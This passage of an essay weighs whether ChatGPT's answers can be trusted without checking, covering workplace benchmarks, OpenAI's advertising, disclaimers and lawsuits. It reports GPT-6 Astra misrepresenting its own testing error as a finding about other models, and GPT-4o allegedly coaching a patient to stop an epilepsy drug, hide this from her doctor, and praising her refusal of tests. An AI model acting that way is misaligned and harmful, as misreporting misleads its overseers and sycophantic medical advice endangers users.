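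The models do much worse when they are held to the standard of a competent employee's everyday work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, a mistake that a reader couldn't have caught by looking up a fact.

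Newer models didn't change this conclusion. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. The result is slightly less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from the October round once a model could usually do it, and a test that drops the tasks models can pass will keep showing failures.

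The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, used another standard, the work of paid freelancers. Human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as the freelancer's on 15.8% of projects. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 2.5% for the best model when the test first came out.

These results are compatible. In the physics test, someone had already turned a research question into a calculation with one right answer. Chandra and colleagues found the models much weaker at choosing a worthwhile problem or at switching to an easier one when stuck. Epoch's tasks leave more of that judgement to the model. Turley was talking about whether someone can take ChatGPT's answer as fact, which neither test quite measures.

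People already trust doctors who sometimes make mistakes, so this standard may seem harsh on ChatGPT. The usual reply is that human experts' mistakes are easier to predict, and that the experts can be held responsible for them. A dermatologist is more likely to be wrong about hearts than about skin, and can suggest seeing a cardiologist. A patient harmed by bad advice can complain to a licensing body or sue. A model may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks a similar question, and it can be wrong in any field without changing its tone.

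Being able to locate errors is the stronger half of this reply, because it tells people which answers to check. Accountability gives experts a reason to be careful and provides some redress, but it doesn't make a particular diagnosis right. Experts' errors aren't always easy to locate either. The doctors who worked without AI lost a quarter of the marks, and their patients would have struggled to identify the mistakes.

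If ChatGPT outperformed the experts, "ask an expert instead" would stop being good advice, but checking its answers with an expert could still be useful. In the invented example of the doctor and ChatGPT, the doctor was wrong three times as often, yet the patient still gained a great deal from hearing both, provided that the patient could settle the disagreements.

"All domains" is the hardest part to defend. In a field where ChatGPT had passed the test, a warning to double-check would waste people's time and make them more likely to ignore the same warning in other fields. OpenAI could drop the advice one field at a time, much as professional licences each cover one field. The best argument against this is that a single question can span several fields. A question about selling a house during a divorce involves tax, property and family law, and the person asking may not know which parts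 belong to which field. ChatGPT would have to work that out itself, and could get that wrong too.

Fields are also too broad a unit for deciding when to tell people to double-check ChatGPT. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) described Anthropic's latest model as often expert but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He added that these gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. Within theoretical physics, for example, OpenAI might reasonably stop telling people to double-check a well-posed calculation but still warn them about the model's choice of what to calculate.

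## Trust and usefulness in a product that makes mistakes

ChatGPT is most useful to people who have no expert to turn to, but they are also the least able to check its answers. A waiter with a second job and a letter from the tax office has little chance of noticing an error, yet needs the answer far more than a tax lawyer, who could usually spot the error and might not need to ask. Telling people to double-check doesn't help much if they have nothing to check the answer against.

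### Turley's case for the high-stakes uses

Turley wanted ChatGPT to serve these people. He told Heath that medicine, law and similar fields "have a lot of barriers to entry", apparently meaning the obstacles facing people who need help. Earlier in the interview, while discussing users in emotional distress, he said OpenAI could "just disable these use cases", but he thought that was the easy way out and would abandon people with nobody else to talk to.

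His team's test for such uses was whether they would recommend ChatGPT to a struggling family member "unequivocally and with confidence". Heath suggested that ChatGPT hadn't passed the test and that people were using it anyway. Turley replied that he couldn't confidently say it had failed, though it had sometimes fallen short. He also said that OpenAI learns much of what a model can do only after releasing it. If so, some people will always rely on ChatGPT before anyone knows whether to recommend it.

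OpenAI was already promoting those uses. When it launched GPT-5, a week before the interview came out, it called the model its best yet for health questions. The launch event featured a woman with cancer, married to an OpenAI employee, who had used ChatGPT to understand her biopsy report and to weigh radiotherapy when her doctors disagreed. OpenAI also said in the launch post that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. In January 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in the app where people can connect their medical records. OpenAI has since advertised lower error rates on medical and legal prompts.

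### Subscriptions and advertising

Part of Turley's case for trusting OpenAI was its business model. He said people could use the product for free and subscribe if they liked it, and "there's no other angle there". He contrasted this with social media, where he thought a company's business incentives conflicted with doing the right thing. Subscriptions, he said, were "so deeply aligned with our users".

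This is about half right. A flat fee gives OpenAI little reason to stretch out a conversation, since every extra message adds to its computing bill. But people subscribe because they believe the answers are good, and a subscriber who doesn't notice that an answer is false will be as happy with it as with a true one, at least until it does some damage. OpenAI therefore risks losing subscribers mainly over the errors they notice. Users are likely to notice the smallest share of errors in the high-stakes uses Turley wanted to pursue.

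Turley was wary of advertising, which he said had "a lot of cons", but he refused to rule it out. He valued ChatGPT having "no other stakeholder in the middle". He was also considering taking a cut of purchases. His biggest worry about this was that even if the recommendations were independent, users might not realise it.

Five months later, in January 2026, Fidji Simo announced a test of ads in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The test would cover adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Simo promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that OpenAI would put trust ahead of revenue. During the test, no ads would appear near discussions of health, mental health or politics.

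According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI selects ChatGPT's ads with a system separate from the one that writes replies. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and has a language model read the chat and suggest ads. If this works as described, an advertiser can't buy a favourable mention in the answer, though the conversation still determines which ad appears underneath.

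OpenAI has since narrowed its exclusion of health from advertising. TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* dates the first change to April, when OpenAI stopped excluding medical, legal and financial advice as a category. By August it was accepting some health and finance advertisers, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). A health insurer can now be approved to advertise, but its ads are not allowed to appear while someone is describing symptoms or asking about a diagnosis.

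OpenAI did not break a promise, because Simo's exclusion covered only the test. But an exclusion for "personal health" is harder to enforce than one for "health". Someone who asks which vitamins help with tiredness may be shopping or describing the first sign of an illness, and OpenAI's software has to distinguish the two.

OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the ads. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she believes that building advertising on an archive of what people told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs creates a serious risk of manipulation, though she doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself. She did not trust OpenAI to keep to its own rules as the business grew.

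OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, less than 200 days after the ads launched. By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI defends the ads on the grounds that they pay for free access. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that people could avoid them by moving to a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. People who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer are therefore the most likely to see ads, but without the revenue they might get a worse free product. In March OpenAI added that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is some evidence that ads haven't put people off, but not that the answers are as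 independent as before, because users who couldn't detect a change would keep trusting them.

Nobody in this dispute has shown that an advertiser changed an answer. But OpenAI now loses a chance to show an ad when a free user takes a question elsewhere, so Turley's "no other angle" no longer describes the business. OpenAI's argument now has to rest on Simo's pledge not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, rather than on its business model.

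### What warnings do

In August 2025 Heath asked whether OpenAI might stop telling people to double-check within a year. OpenAI was still giving that advice in late October 2026, in a help article titled *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* It warns users there that the model can sound confident when it is wrong. It also tells them, "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source," and encourages them to "verify important information from reliable sources."

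That is sensible advice, but it reverses the order in Turley's prediction. It assumes that people will ask ChatGPT first, which is probably realistic.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw that people might not heed such warnings. On the company's podcast in June 2025, he said that people trust ChatGPT very highly, which he found interesting because AI hallucinates. He thought people shouldn't trust the technology that much.

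There is little direct evidence on how often people check AI answers, and what exists isn't encouraging. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page showed an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits. The study covered Google rather than ChatGPT, most searches don't matter much, and people can check a fact without clicking those links. But if people checked ChatGPT's answers that rarely, they would miss most of its errors.

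Warnings attached to particular answers seem to work better than ones shown all the time. In an experiment published in 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are wrong. A notice under all 100 doesn't help the reader find those 5. If the model instead flags 20 answers, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones, then 1 in 5 flagged answers is wrong, compared with 1 in 80 of the rest. A reader who checks only the flagged answers finds 80% of the errors with a fifth of the work.

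This depends on the model being able to predict, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong, and its tendency to guess suggests that it often can't. A flag that missed most errors could do harm, because readers would assume that unflagged answers were safe to trust.

### Warnings as a legal defence

A warning can matter in court even when few people act on it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT made up an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, given OpenAI's warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. The court also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor damages.

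The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI. The journalist knew that ChatGPT made mistakes. He checked the accusation, as users are warned to do, soon established that it was false, and never published it. A case in which a reader believed the accusation and repeated it would be harder for OpenAI to defend, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

noyb, a privacy group based in Austria, attacked the disclaimer itself. In March 2025 it complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children. European law requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate, and noyb argued that a note saying the output may be wrong does not satisfy that duty.

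noyb has the better of the argument on one point at least. A warning asks the reader to take care, but the reader isn't the person whom the false statement is about. The man in Norway had no way of making strangers check.

### When the second opinion replaces the first

Users or their families have brought the more recent cases. On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and Altman over her death. Ward (2026) describes the allegations in *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*. No court has tested them.

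Wan was taking lamotrigine, a prescribed epilepsy drug. She was losing her job at Amazon and had job interviews coming up, and she worried that the drug was slowing her speech. According to the complaint, in January GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days. It also allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor at an appointment that month. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and ChatGPT praised the decision. She died in February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents allege that stopping the drug contributed.

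OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and noted that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o on 13 February, about a day after the date given for her death.

If the allegations are true, Wan had a doctor, a prescription and a way to settle a disagreement between her doctor and ChatGPT, which most people who ask ChatGPT about medicine lack. A differing second opinion could have been useful if she had raised it at her appointment. By advising her to keep quiet, ChatGPT would have prevented the doctor from responding and left her with only its own opinion.

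Ordinary fact-checking might not have saved her either. Ward cites the drug's official label, which warns against stopping abruptly and calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks. Someone who looked up only the timing could have found a 25-day plan reassuring. But the label covers how to stop the drug, and whether a particular patient should stop is a medical judgement. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that doctors considered the reduction unsafe.

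*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an earlier exchange in which Wan asked whether she could cut antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT reportedly approved, calling this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. The term was easier to check, and several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard of it. By then Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT and had told it that she saw it as a friend, so she may not have been inclined to look the term up.

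OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it within days because users missed it. Turley told Heath that GPT-5 was "much less sycophantic", and also that he would love to keep GPT-4o available unless there was a major reason not to. This doesn't mean GPT-5 would have answered Wan differently, but the episode shows that what users want from a model can conflict with what makes it safe to rely on.

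Two other suits make related claims. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* concerns Sam Nelson, a student who died in May 2025 after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice about combining drugs. OpenAI again replied that the version was no longer available, and added that ChatGPT "is not a substitute" for medical care, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers the other suit, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His account conflicts with Turley's prediction that people would use ChatGPT when they otherwise wouldn't have gone to the doctor.

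The reply about old versions addresses only whether today's ChatGPT is dangerous, not whether the version these people used was. OpenAI replaces models faster than courts decide cases, so it can give the same reply in almost any suit. OpenAI's warnings may also help it less than they did in Georgia. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A general notice to check important information is a weak answer to a claim that the product told a patient to hide something from her doctor.

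Besides damages, Nelson's side wants OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until scientific testing and independent oversight have shown it to be safe, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Turley holds a similar view, that a medical model must be proved good as well as be good. The two sides disagree about whether people should be able to use it in the meantime.

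### The people it helps

A pause would also do harm, though it would be harder to see. A death after bad advice can produce a lawsuit and a chat log, but a timely hospital visit prompted by ChatGPT usually produces neither. A handful of lawsuits among more than a billion weekly users therefore can't show whether ChatGPT does more medical harm than good.

In 2023 the American programme Today reported on a boy with chronic pain whose mother had taken him to 17 doctors over three years. She typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord. The doctors had missed it, but the mother couldn't know ChatGPT was right until a neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis.

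Stronger evidence comes from a 2025 report by OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, on almost 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that reviewed their decisions as they worked and alerted them to possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the trial did not find a significant difference in how patients later said they felt. The trial is still good evidence that a second opinion from a language model can help in ordinary care when a trained person decides what to do with it.

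The results are worse for people on their own, whom Turley most wanted to reach. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Tested without users, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35%, and were no better at choosing where to seek care than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. The models dated from 2024, and current ones may do better. But participants often left out important details or failed to pick out the right one of the model's suggestions. A more knowledgeable model would fix the first problem only if it asked for the missing details.
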